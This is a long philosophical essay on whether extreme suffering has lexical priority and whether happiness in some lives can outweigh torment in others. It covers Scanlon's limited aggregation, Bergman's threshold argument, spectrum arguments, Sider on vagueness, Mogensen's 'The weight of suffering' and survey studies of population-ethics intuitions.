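The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in favour of limited aggregation. A technician is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Leaving him there seems wrong, no matter how many people are watching.

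But limited aggregation can produce a cycle of priorities. If we add thirty people with toothaches, each with a badness of 500, their total is 15,000. Toothaches count against broken legs, which total 12,000, so the toothaches come before the legs. The legs come before the agony. But a toothache is only a twentieth as bad as the agony, too minor to count against it, so the agony comes before the toothaches. Defenders can reply that the rule is about whom to help, not about which outcome is better, but the relief worker still has to choose who gets the painkillers.

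Limited aggregation also gives preventing torment no automatic priority over preventing the deaths of billions. Death is a grave complaint too, and most people who accept the rule would let a large number of deaths count against one person's torture.

### Bergman's argument for a threshold

Most utilitarians assume that enough happiness can offset any suffering. In 2025 Aaron Bergman argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that they should drop this assumption and keep the rest of their theory.

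Bergman starts with five utilitarian premises: only consequences matter, well-being is the only consequence that matters, everyone's well-being counts equally, a world's value is the sum of the well-being in it, and the best world is the one with the largest sum. None of these premises requires well-being to behave like ordinary numbers. A utilitarian could describe each world by a pair (*S*, *H*), where *S* is the number of episodes of catastrophic suffering and *H* is the total of all other well-being. They could add the two parts separately and rank worlds by lowest *S*, using *H* only to break ties. The empty world (0, 0) would be better than (1, 10^100). This ranking is impartial and lets people add up well-being, but no amount of *H* makes up for one more episode of catastrophic suffering.

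Some utilitarians reply with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, outcomes can be assigned ordinary numbers so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. One condition, *continuity*, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is a wonderful future, B a dull one and C a future of torture, believers in lexical priority prefer B to every such gamble, however small the chance of torture, so the theorem doesn't apply to their preferences.

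Bergman is right that the premises leave room for a threshold and that a person can consistently believe in one. But rejecting continuity means, as Bergman accepts, that any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering, however tiny, comes before everything else. One critic on the forum pointed out that even someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would first have to work out which carries the smaller risk of extreme suffering, and could consider taste only if the risks were exactly equal.

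Bergman argues for a threshold by imagining a perfectly rational and informed being who cares only about its own pleasure and pain, and who will live through every life in the world. What is best for this being is also what is best by utilitarian standards. Bergman would refuse seventy years of the worst conceivable torture no matter how much happiness followed, and thinks he would still refuse if he were ideally rational. If the ideal being would also refuse, no amount of happiness can offset that torture.

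This part of the argument is much weaker. By definition, the ideal being cares about pleasure and pain "in exact proportion to their hedonic significance", meaning how good or bad they really are. It accepts the deal for a large enough reward if the torture is only finitely bad, but refuses if nothing can outweigh the torture. We can't say what the being would choose until we know which is true, so the only evidence is what real people think they would choose. They disagree, and one commenter would take the deal "in a heartbeat".

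Another critic asked whether refusing 10^10 years of bliss as a reward feels any different from refusing 10^100. If it doesn't, people may be refusing because they can't grasp such numbers rather than because they have judged that no number would be enough. Even if nothing could offset seventy years of the worst conceivable torture, something might offset an hour of a cluster headache.

The same critic posed a harder problem, which compares suffering with other suffering. In one world, seventy years of suffering above the threshold are followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. In the other, the suffering above the threshold is an hour shorter, but all two trillion lives are miserable, at a level just below the threshold. Lexical priority favours the second world. Bergman called objections like this the strongest against his view, and wrote during the discussion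 that he had moved some way towards thinking he was wrong about suffering, though not about the logic.

### From torture to a hundredth of it in 459 steps

A more general argument against thresholds, which philosophers call a *spectrum argument*, starts with one person being tortured. It seems worse if a hundred people suffer torture that is 1% milder, and worse again if ten thousand people suffer torture 1% milder than that. After 459 such steps, the intensity is just under a hundredth of the original (0.99^459). If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then some number of people suffering at this much lower intensity is worse than one person being tortured.

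After 459 steps there are 10^918 victims, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which makes the conclusion easy to dismiss. But the argument doesn't need such large numbers. If 2% more victims are enough to make up for each 1% drop in intensity, the same steps lead to only about 8,900 people. Someone who thinks badness rises with the fourth power of intensity would want about 4.1% more victims at each step, which leads to about 100 million. So the spectrum argument doesn't rule out giving extra weight to intense suffering. A steeper weight only increases the number of victims needed at the end, whereas a threshold implies that at some step no number would be enough.

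Alastair Norcross accepts the conclusion of such chains, that enough headaches are worse than a death. He points out that people already accept speed limits high enough to cause some deaths, because they are convenient for many drivers. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels find the conclusion so hard to believe that they see it as a reason to doubt transitivity. Someone who believes in a threshold can keep transitivity by denying that every step in the chain makes things worse.

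The best-known version comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginable number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky thought the specks were worse. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends this answer and tries to show what rejecting it commits someone to. Suppose someone thinks that no number of slightly milder pains could be as bad as one ten-minute pain. Bentham's Bulldog replaces that pain with 100,000 equally intense pains that are a second shorter, then replaces each of those in the same way, and so on until every pain lasts one second. The last step makes each pain imperceptibly milder but ten minutes long. Anyone who denies that these milder pains can be worse than the original must say either that shortening a pain by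 one second outweighs having 100,000 times as many victims, or that an imperceptible drop in intensity outweighs making a pain last 600 times as long.

Bentham's Bulldog also borrows an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems better than a 1 in *N* chance of preventing one torture, if *N* is large enough. Suppose the same choice arises in each of *N* distant galaxies. If what happens in one galaxy doesn't affect what is best in another, it is better to spare the toes in all of them. But *N* independent chances of 1 in *N* give about a 63% chance of preventing at least one torture, and with ten times as many galaxies the chance is over 99.99%. So sparing enough stubbed toes is better than almost certainly preventing a torture. The argument can't persuade someone who, like Bergman, puts any chance of torture ahead of any number of stubbed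 toes. Norcross's example of speed limits is more persuasive, because it involves risks that people actually take.

The feeling that no number of dust specks could be as bad as torture counts against all this. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people are poor judges of large numbers, and will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. This is a good reason to distrust that feeling, and also a reason to distrust Bergman's feeling that no amount of bliss would be enough.

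One reader of the essay answered that a trillion weak radio waves can't knock an electron loose, though a single gamma ray can. Likewise, dust specks and torture activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits, so a trillion specks never produce agony. That is true, but the disputed claim is that an outcome without any agony could still be worse than one with some, and facts about nerves can't settle that. They could matter if they showed that pain jumps from bearable to unbearable with nothing in between, because then one of the steps in the chain would be large.

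Giving up transitivity has drawbacks. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each of three trades and end up with what they started with, three cents poorer. Giving up transitivity may also fail to solve the problem. Bentham's Bulldog cites an argument by Theron Pummer that the problem arises even without it. A believer in thresholds thinks that enough pains near the top of the chain would be worse than the torture, but that no number of pains at the bottom would be. Somewhere in between, there must be a level at which enough pains would be worse than the torture, even though no number of pains 1% milder would be.

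### If the threshold applies to the total

Someone who believes in a threshold might want many lesser pains to be able to cross it together. In *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, Alexander rejects both the version that allows this and the version that doesn't.

If the threshold applies to the intensity of one person's suffering, a mugger can exploit it. The mugger threatens to push one person above the threshold unless you make a million people suffer just below it. You agree, because no amount of suffering below the threshold can outweigh suffering above it. Then the mugger asks for ten more victims, and then another ten, and you never have a reason to refuse.

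If the threshold applies to total suffering instead, enough minor pains can cross it. But if the total is just below the threshold, one more person stepping on a Lego brick would matter more than any amount of joy for billions of others. Worse, remote events would matter, as they do when value is capped. A pinprick could stop being worth enduring for an ice cream because someone broke a leg in another galaxy. Once the total passes the threshold, the view becomes the same as negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering.

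Alexander complains that the first version recommends worlds with more total suffering. Bergman calls this circular, because it assumes that the suffering of a million people adds up to more than one person's extreme suffering, which is the point they disagree about. Bergman is right about the wording, but even without the word "total", it is just as troubling that the mugger demands that a million people scream so that one person can scream very slightly less.

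### Sider's judge

Believers in hell face a similar problem about where to draw a line. Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, argues that no just God could divide everyone between heaven and a far worse hell. His argument relies on the principle that cases that differ only slightly should not be treated very differently. For example, if Sally works slightly better than Jimmy, it would be unjust to pay her far more.

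Suppose God judged people by how many obscenities they had uttered, and there were people with every number from none to a million. For some number *N*, a person with *N* obscenities would go to hell while a person with *N* − 1 went to heaven. The same would happen if God judged by charitable gifts, kind acts or any other quality that comes in degrees. Faith has borderline cases too, although many Christians think that a person either has it or doesn't. Examples are the drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday, and the child who confesses the faith at ten, or nine, or eight, and then forgets it. Sider imagines a long line of people, from the clearly faithful to the clearly faithless, each with a mind almost exactly like the next one's. The first goes to heaven and the last to hell, so somewhere in the line one person goes to heaven and the next goes to hell.

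A threshold for extreme suffering has the same structure, because a tiny difference in badness makes an unlimited difference in priority. The relief worker's threshold was a badness of 9,000. Someone whose pain is at 8,999 is almost exactly as badly off as someone at 9,000, but under lexical priority the worker must help the person at 9,000 before any number of people at 8,999.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. On this view, one grain of sand can separate a heap from a non-heap, and God might know exactly where faith begins. Sider replies that even if such a boundary exists, it has no moral importance. If losing one hair in the shower makes a man bald, he has no more reason to mourn that hair than the one he lost the day before. The same reply applies to anyone who defends a threshold by appealing to a hidden boundary in the meaning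 of "extreme", because a sharp line in a word's meaning is no reason to treat pains on one side of it as infinitely more important.

Sider also considers the parable of the vineyard, in which a landowner pays those who worked for one hour as much as those who worked all day, and tells those who complain that he may be generous with his own money. God might say the same to Goofus, who deserves hell, while saving Gallant out of generosity. But the landowner's money is limited, and arbitrary generosity is harder to excuse when it means rescuing one person from agony and abandoning someone almost exactly like him.

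In *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, Dougherty and Poston (2008) accept Sider's principle but deny that any real Goofus and Gallant exist. God could create only people who differ enough to be divided fairly, and could hide the differences so that nobody knew who was going where. Two men might commit identical murders, one without misgivings and the other hating his desire to do it, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. So our failure to notice such differences is poor evidence that there are none. They add that a rule for distributing medicine isn't unjust merely because it would go wrong in cases that never arise.

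Their reply shows that God and a divided afterlife could be compatible, but it gives no evidence that the gaps exist. It helps thresholds for suffering even less, because nobody has arranged for pains to avoid the region near the line, and an engineer who could build conscious software might be able to set its suffering at any level. A theory of value also has to rank possible outcomes, including ones that never happen. The point about medicine is more useful to a charity, which can work with a rough threshold if every case it faces is either clear torture or a mild headache.

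The parallel is also limited because Sider's principle concerns how a judge treats people, while a threshold concerns how bad outcomes are. Ranking one outcome above another punishes nobody, so a theory of value could contain a jump without anyone acting unjustly. The charge of injustice applies only when somebody uses the threshold to decide whom to help, as the relief worker does. Even then, Sider allows that human institutions sometimes need arbitrary cutoffs. A college with 500 places must turn away the 501st applicant, who may be almost as good as the 500th. Relief workers face a similar limit because their painkillers can run out, whereas God has unlimited room.

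Sider's argument does not rule out an afterlife with many degrees of reward and punishment. The equivalent for suffering is a weight that rises smoothly with intensity, so that someone in slightly worse pain gets slightly more priority.

### Can vagueness save the threshold?

Few believers in lexical priority would say that extreme suffering begins at exactly 9,000. They can say that the line is vague, as it is for height. Imagine a row of 1,000 people, the first 2.5 metres tall and each of the others a millimetre shorter than the one before. A millimetre never seems to make the difference between being tall and not being tall, yet nobody concludes that the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall.

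*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas, 2021) argues that the chain from torture to mild pain may fail for the same reason. Suppose there are 459 acceptable ways to draw the line for extreme suffering, one at each step of the chain. The claim that a particular step makes things worse is then true on 458 of them (99.8%) and false on one. So each claim is nearly true, which explains why people accept it. But wherever the line is drawn, one step does not make things worse, so it is never true that all the steps do.

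Rachels and the philosopher Derek Parfit objected that the two arguments differ, because a step along the chain of pains is supposed to make things worse, while a step along the row of people is supposed to change nothing. Thomas answers with an example about pleasure, in which one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity. If we start with an ecstatic pleasure and keep making it slightly weaker and twice as long, each new pleasure seems to outdo the last. Yet the final one, which is barely noticeable, can't outdo the first, because it contains no ecstasy. The reasoning clearly fails because "ecstatic" is vague. So vagueness can defeat an argument of this form, though Thomas doesn't claim that it always does.

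Bentham's Bulldog only asserts that it could never be vague whether something is infinitely bad. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, identify a real problem with appealing to vagueness, which is that it has to be "radical" to block the usual argument. If a large enough crowd would make things definitely worse at every step from torture down to mild pain, then enough mild pains would definitely be worse than the torture. To avoid that conclusion, there must be a step at which no crowd is large enough, so that even 10^100 people in pain that is 1% milder would not make things definitely worse. That is hard to believe, even if the line is vague.

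The same problem arises if neighbouring outcomes are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Here too, the comparison would have to stay unsettled however many victims were added. Thomas adds that incommensurability can't explain on its own why people are so sure that the larger crowd is worse. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer an explanation in a related debate about populations. Some populations in a chain may be only "almost better" than their neighbours, and a series of almost-better steps needn't lead to something better.

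### Can a threshold arrive gradually?

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) uses a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to argue that lexical priority need not begin at any single step. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but that enough stubbed toes can outweigh one or two seconds. In the sequence of one stubbed toe, one second of torment, two seconds and three seconds, enough of each item is worse than the next one. For instance, four separate seconds of torment are worse than two seconds. Three seconds of torment have priority over stubbed toes, even though no item has priority over the one just before it.

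This is a counterexample to the claim that lexical priority always requires an infinite jump between single neighbouring items. But the jump returns when we compare groups of items. Enough stubbed toes can outweigh any single second of torment but not three seconds together, so the weight of one second depends on how many others there are. If the three seconds can belong to different people, the weight of one person's torment depends on distant strangers, which is what Alexander objected to. Vinding allows that the seconds may have to be continuous and belong to one person. This is more plausible, because a long pain can break someone who could bear a short one. Even so, stubbed toes can outweigh two seconds of that person's torment but not three, so the answer to Pummer's question still changes somewhere in between.

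The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that everyone already accepts one jump of this kind. A very slightly bad experience is almost the same as a neutral one, yet it is worse than any number of neutral ones. But this is only because neutral experiences aren't bad at all, so any number of them adds up to zero. A pain just below the threshold for extreme suffering is very bad, so it is much harder to see why a million such pains couldn't outweigh one just above it.

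Bergman has a different way to make the threshold less abrupt. The happiness needed to offset a pain might rise faster and faster as the pain approaches the threshold. If the threshold is at 10, one formula would be

happiness needed = *s* / (1 − *s*/10).

A pain of 5 then takes 10 units of happiness to offset, a pain of 9 takes 90, a pain of 9.9 takes 990 and a pain of 9.99 takes 9,990. No finite amount can offset a pain of 10. Bergman thinks that someone who accepts these large amounts just below the threshold has little reason to reject an infinite one.

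The curve is smooth below 10, but it still has a threshold. A pain of 10 can't be offset, although a pain of 9.99, which is only a tenth of a percent lower, can. A rising curve doesn't need a threshold, either. The formula *s*² also rises without limit, but it gives a finite value for every pain. Bergman's best reply is that a pain at the threshold might feel completely different from one just below it, even when their causes are almost the same. Vinding's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020) likewise defines the threshold by how bad an experience feels, not by a physical cause such as the temperature of the object that burns the skin. Water that is a degree hotter could then produce a much worse experience. This would help defend the threshold if no mind could have the experiences in between, but nobody has shown that about human minds, let alone about software that engineers could design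 to have them.

These defences don't remove the jump, though the objections also fail to prove that value can't jump. The case for extra weight is stronger, because the weight can be enormous without being infinite. One of Bergman's critics suggested that someone could believe it takes trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to make up for one second of a cluster headache. The Center for Reducing Suffering recognises that a person can follow lexical priority in practice without believing it in theory.

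The two positions lead to different choices when the chance of extreme suffering is tiny. Suppose an hour of torment is a trillion times as bad as an hour of headache. A 1 in 10^20 chance of the torment is then, in expectation, one hundred-millionth as bad as a certain hour of headache, so anyone who goes by expected value will take the risk to avoid the headache. Someone who gives torment lexical priority must refuse, even if taking the same risk would cure every headache on Earth.

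## Whether happiness in some lives can make up for extreme suffering in others

Someone who would accept an hour of agony in return for a long, happy life can still doubt that other people's happiness makes up for the agony of a person who never shares in it. A patient who has a painful operation and then lives another twenty years gets something in return for the pain, but would get nothing if those years went to a stranger.

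Trading one person's suffering for other people's happiness looks more like a trade-off within a single life if everyone faces the same risk. Suppose a trillion people each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of lifelong torment and otherwise get a wonderful life. On average, one of them will be tormented. If that risk is worth taking, the lottery was a good deal for everyone beforehand, including the loser. But people who don't exist yet can't agree to a gamble. And even if the lottery is fair, it doesn't compensate the loser, who gets no more from the winners' happiness than a victim chosen on purpose would.

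Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, complains that people who think pleasure can outweigh suffering rarely explain what this means or why it should be true. They could simply mean that a world containing both is better than an empty one, even if no one is compensated for their suffering. That claim is clear but needs an argument, and most of the arguments come from *population ethics*, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

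### The total view and its repugnant conclusions

On the *total view*, one population is better than another if it has more total well-being. Suppose +100 stands for a splendid life, +1 for a life barely worth living, −1 for a life not quite worth living, and −100 for a life of torment.

| World | Who lives there | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at +100 | 1 trillion |
| B | 1.1 trillion people at +1 | 1.1 trillion |
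| C | 10 billion people at −100 and 2.1 trillion at +1 | 1.1 trillion |

World B has a greater total than world A, so it is better on the total view. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. World C is also better than world A on this view, even though it replaces each splendid life with a tormented one. Philosophers call this the *very repugnant conclusion*. The essay *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* explains that the tormented can far outnumber the happy people they replace. With a trillion people in torment, just over 101 trillion lives at +1 would still make a world better than A.

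Giving torment extra weight doesn't avoid the conclusion, because some number of barely good lives is still enough. If each tormented life counts a thousand times as much, world C needs about a quadrillion barely good lives instead of two trillion.

One alternative is to count a life as an improvement only if it is better than some *critical level*, say +5. A life at +1 then counts as −4 and a life at −100 as −105, so world C is far worse than A. But a million tormented people then count as −105 million, and 27 million people whose lives are slightly worth living count as −108 million, so the world full of torment is better, which is at least as strange. Michael Huemer, who defends the total view in *In Defense of Repugnance*, calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and thinks it far more ridiculous than Parfit's conclusion. Parfit (2016) thought the name "sadistic" was unfair, because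 people who hold the view would regret the existence of the tormented, but he couldn't see how the view could be true.

Spears and Budolfson (2018) argue in *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable* that all leading theories imply the very repugnant conclusion. Spears and Budolfson (2021) prove in *Repugnant conclusions* that any plausible ranking of populations implies some repugnant conclusion. They infer that repugnance can't help anyone choose between theories. Some of these conclusions involve a large background population whose members each gain a little. On the total view, for example, raising a quadrillion blissful people from +99 to +100 would more than make up for creating nine trillion people in torment. Even if every theory has repugnant implications, some implications may be worse than others, and creating trillions of tormented people to make blissful people slightly happier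 is a strong candidate for the worst.

### Mogensen's argument

A person who rejects world C might still think that happiness can make up for ordinary misery. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives from five premises the conclusion that some tortured lives are so bad that adding even one makes a population worse, no matter how many happy people are added with it. This conclusion is about whole lives, so it doesn't apply to an hour of agony in an otherwise good life. Mogensen doesn't endorse it, but wants to find out what we would have to give up to avoid it.

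| Premise | What it says | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good | Populations that can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Rankings that go in circles |
| Separability | People whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking | Judging a world by its average well-being |
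| Torture beats numbers | Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that just miss being worth living | The total view |
| Always outweighable | Enough lives that aren't worth living, however mildly bad, outweigh any number of good lives | Lives so good that no number of mildly bad ones could outweigh them |

The proof starts from the assumption that one tortured life is no worse than some number of barely bad lives, say a thousand. By separability, two tortured lives are then no worse than one tortured life and a thousand barely bad ones, which are no worse than two thousand barely bad ones. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives are no worse than ten trillion barely bad ones. But many people believe that ten billion tortured lives are worse than *any* number of barely bad ones. If they are right, the assumption is false, and even one tortured life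 is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

Suppose we add a trillion splendid lives to the world. If enough bad lives can always outweigh good ones, then also adding some number of barely bad lives, perhaps a quadrillion, would leave the world worse than if we had added no one. Replacing those barely bad lives with one tortured life would make it worse still. Adding a trillion splendid lives and one tortured life is therefore worse than adding no one, and the same reasoning applies to any number of splendid lives.

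The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. Mogensen cannot take rejecting transitivity seriously. Rejecting separability would mean that the value of new lives could depend on how people fared in ancient Egypt, which is also a problem for capping value.

Completeness is easier to give up, but doing so achieves little, because the other four premises still imply that some number of tortured lives is beyond compensation. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28. Even if the threshold were ten billion tortured lives, each person's chance of living such a life would have to be below one in 10^18 to keep the expected number under it.

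The remaining premises concern torture and outweighing. On the total view, 1.1 trillion lives at a welfare level of −1 are worse than 10 billion lives at −100. Tim Mulgan discussed this Reverse Repugnant Conclusion in 2002 and found it at least as repugnant as Parfit's original, but the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson said they couldn't see why it was repugnant at all. Anyone who accepts spectrum arguments, which lead from torture to mild pain in small steps, has already accepted something similar.

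Mogensen's argument assumes a threshold between tortured lives and barely bad ones, so it can't persuade people who doubt that such a threshold exists. It should worry people who accept the threshold but hope that happiness can make up for torture. They need to explain why enough mild misery could outweigh any amount of happiness but could never outweigh torture.

They can do so by denying that bad lives always outweigh good ones. *Lexical total utilitarianism*, one theory of this kind, describes each life by two numbers (*a*, *b*). The first measures how the life goes in what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second covers more trivial goods and bads. The theory adds up each kind separately and compares the totals for *a* first. A life that just misses being worth living might be (0, −1), and a deeply good life (1, 0). One deeply good life and a trillion barely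 bad ones then add up to

(1, −10^12),

which is better than (0, 0). If a tortured life is (−50, 0), fifty-one deeply good lives are enough to make up for it. Southan, in *Summary*, a short account of Mogensen's paper, also notes that giving up this premise leaves room for happy lives to outweigh tortured ones.

This has consequences for animals. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and Knowles and colleagues found that about 28% of such birds had some pain from leg problems just before slaughter. Mogensen suspects that if these lives aren't worth living, they may fall only slightly short. On lexical total utilitarianism, one deeply good human life would then outweigh the misery of nine billion such chickens, or even nine trillion. This result is convenient for people who eat chicken, and it is a reason to be careful before giving up the premise.

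### The child in Omelas

Some defenders of the view that happiness in some lives can't make up for extreme suffering in others appeal directly to examples like Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child by using her for the benefit of others. He imagines instead that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

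In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding replies that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst suffering. Vinding also points out that destroying a city causes harms besides the loss of happiness. Vinding suggests asking whether it would be good to create the city and the sufferer where nobody existed before. This is a better test because it involves no rescue, no destruction and no existing people who might lose something.

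Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* adds that the real world is much worse than Omelas, since about 200 million people put their lives in the lowest category in a worldwide happiness survey. That is a good reason to help them, but it doesn't show that happiness in other lives can't make up for their suffering. The lowest category includes many kinds of life, and some of those people may still be glad to be alive.

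Mogensen sees the conclusion's apparent support for human extinction as its greatest cost, but that charge needs a separate discussion.

### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

If creating happy people adds no value, their happiness cannot make up for the misery of others. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Another philosopher, Jeff McMahan, later gave the name *Asymmetry* to the view that there is a strong reason not to have a child who would be miserable, but little or no reason to have a child just because it would be happy.

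Johann Frick has tried to explain the Asymmetry by comparing procreation to promising. People have a reason not to make promises they will break, but no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, anyone who creates a person ought to make sure the person's life goes well, but nobody has to create people just to meet this standard. Another explanation is that existence can be worse for someone than never existing, but can't be better. This sounds arbitrary, since if a miserable person can be worse off for having been born, it is hard to see why a happy one can't be better off.

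Treating happy lives as neutral also causes a logical problem. Suppose adding Ann at a wellbeing level of +50 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and adding her at +100 does too. The two worlds with Ann are then equally good, yet she is much happier in one of them. A defender can reply that the worlds with Ann are incomparable with the world without her, meaning neither better, worse, nor exactly as good. But if Ann's birth also makes Bob slightly worse off, the resulting world may still be incomparable with the original instead of worse. Her happiness would in effect cancel a harm to Bob, which a neutral addition shouldn't be able to do. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that most interpretations of neutrality also give people reasons to prefer an empty future.

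Even if the Asymmetry is true, it gives extreme suffering no special status. In its strict form, a billion new lives at +100 can't make up for one new life at −100, but they can't make up for one at −1 either. Someone who thinks torment matters out of proportion to its amount still has to give it extra weight or adopt a threshold.

### Views on which happiness has no value of its own

The philosopher Christoph Fehige went further in 1998 with *antifrustrationism*, the view that having a satisfied desire is no better than never having had the desire. Suppose someone paints a tree red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a satisfied desire, but she is no better off. If all desires are like this, even the best possible life, in which every desire is satisfied, is only as good as no life. Any real life is worse because some of its desires are frustrated.

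The example works well for a desire that comes from a pill, but less well for other goods. Someone who unexpectedly hears beautiful music seems to gain something even if they had no prior wish to hear it. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (2000), grants that Fehige's theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because it implies that no life is worth living. But he thinks a reasonable theory of welfare should roughly respect common sense about the value of life.

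Teo Ajantaival, a researcher who defends a family of such views, calls them *minimalist*. They measure well-being by the absence of something bad, such as frustration, craving or pain. On these views, happiness can still be valuable because of what it does, as when a cheerful nurse makes patients less afraid. But happiness that relieves nobody's suffering can't make up for torment, so the views avoid world C.

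Minimalist views still allow some trades of this kind. If pains add up, sparing a quadrillion people one unit of pain each is worth more than preventing nine trillion lives at −100. Ajantaival considers this less repugnant than creating torment to increase bliss, because the change relieves suffering. That seems right, but the nine trillion people would suffer just as much in either case. To give them priority, a minimalist has to add a threshold and accept the problems that thresholds bring.

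### Atrocities on an astronomical scale

Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the constant, extreme suffering of, for example, trillions of beings. He calls this the Astronomical Atrocity Problem. A good future might well contain trillions of people suffering this way. If 10^28 people will live and one in 10^15 is tormented, ten trillion people will be tormented, even if everyone else is happy.

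This is a powerful way to make people face what "a mostly good future" could include. But if separability is true, the number of victims doesn't add a new argument. Suppose one tormented person and a quadrillion happy ones are together better than nobody. Then adding a second such group is also an improvement, and so is adding each further group up to the ten-trillionth. Anyone who thinks happiness can't make up for the suffering of the ten trillion victims must either say the same about one victim among a quadrillion happy people or give up separability.

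One way to give it up is to hold that each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. Parfit thought that the badness of extra suffering never declines. He found it more plausible that the value of extra happiness does, but eventually rejected that idea because of its implications. Suppose that happy lives can never add up to more than a trillion units. Ten billion tormented lives at −100 each would then cancel out any number of happy lives. But this view caps value, so remote events would matter again.

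### The best case for the total view

William MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad is also an argument that creating a flourishing life is good. He imagines happy children growing up to have loving, accomplished lives, and finds it intuitive that their existence makes the world at least a little better. Richard Yetter Chappell, who also defends the value of good lives, argues that the Asymmetry loses its initial appeal on reflection.

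Their case is stronger when the example involves no extreme suffering. Suppose one planet is bare rock, while on another ten billion people live long, loving and creative lives, each with a single headache. On a strict minimalist view, the bare rock is better because it has no headaches. On the Asymmetry, the second planet's happiness adds nothing. Critics who accept either result to avoid the conclusion about world C have to consider whether that result is easier to believe than the conclusion about world C.

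Vinding objects that MacAskill's "any argument" claims too much, because suffering is a problem for the person who has it, whereas missing happiness is a problem for nobody if the person never exists. Vinding also suspects that the example of the children is ambiguous. They already exist, so a reader may be thinking of how bad it would be for their lives to end.

Vinding's own account of why death is bad is less convincing. In the essays, he recalls once believing that failing to create happy people was as tragic as death, since both leave less happiness in the world. He now thinks death is bad because it involves suffering and frustrated preferences, not because consciousness ends, which also happens every night in sleep. But a contented baby has few plans for death to frustrate. Its painless death still seems terrible for the baby, not just for its parents, and the obvious explanation is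 that the baby loses a good life.

Even if MacAskill and Chappell are right that good lives have value, those lives may not make up for torment. Mogensen's argument doesn't assume that happy lives are worthless. Someone can believe that a flourishing planet is much better than bare rock and still think that adding one life of torture would make it no longer better. Defenders of the total view also need to claim that good and bad lives belong on a single scale, and their best support for this is the number of problems that arise for people who deny it.

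### What people say about happiness and suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments on what ordinary people think about these questions. The 5,776 participants were mostly or entirely in the United States. Mogensen was one of the researchers, and the Center on Long-Term Risk helped fund the work.

The first experiment divided 474 people into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest always felt as if someone were torturing them. This group said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The average was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life, and its average was 75%.

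The similarity is striking because only the second group judged lives in which the sufferers also got the happiness. If participants had cared much about that difference, they should have demanded more happiness when it went to someone else. But Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the hard question about a population by imagining the same mixture in one life. If so, they never really considered whether happiness in some lives can make up for suffering in others.

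The next experiment used a scale from −100 to +100. In a third experiment, the happiness and suffering were described as equally intense. The last column shows how many happy people there would need to be for each unhappy person to break even if happiness and suffering were simply added together.

| Happiness and suffering compared | Share who had to be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Plain sum |
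|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 | 1 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 | 100 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Mild and equally intense | 62% | 1.6 | 1 |

People demanded more happiness than suffering even when they accepted that the two were equally intense, which suggests that many give suffering some extra weight. But 37% of the 278 participants in the experiment with equal intensities thought 50% or 51% happiness was enough, and 51% was the most common answer.

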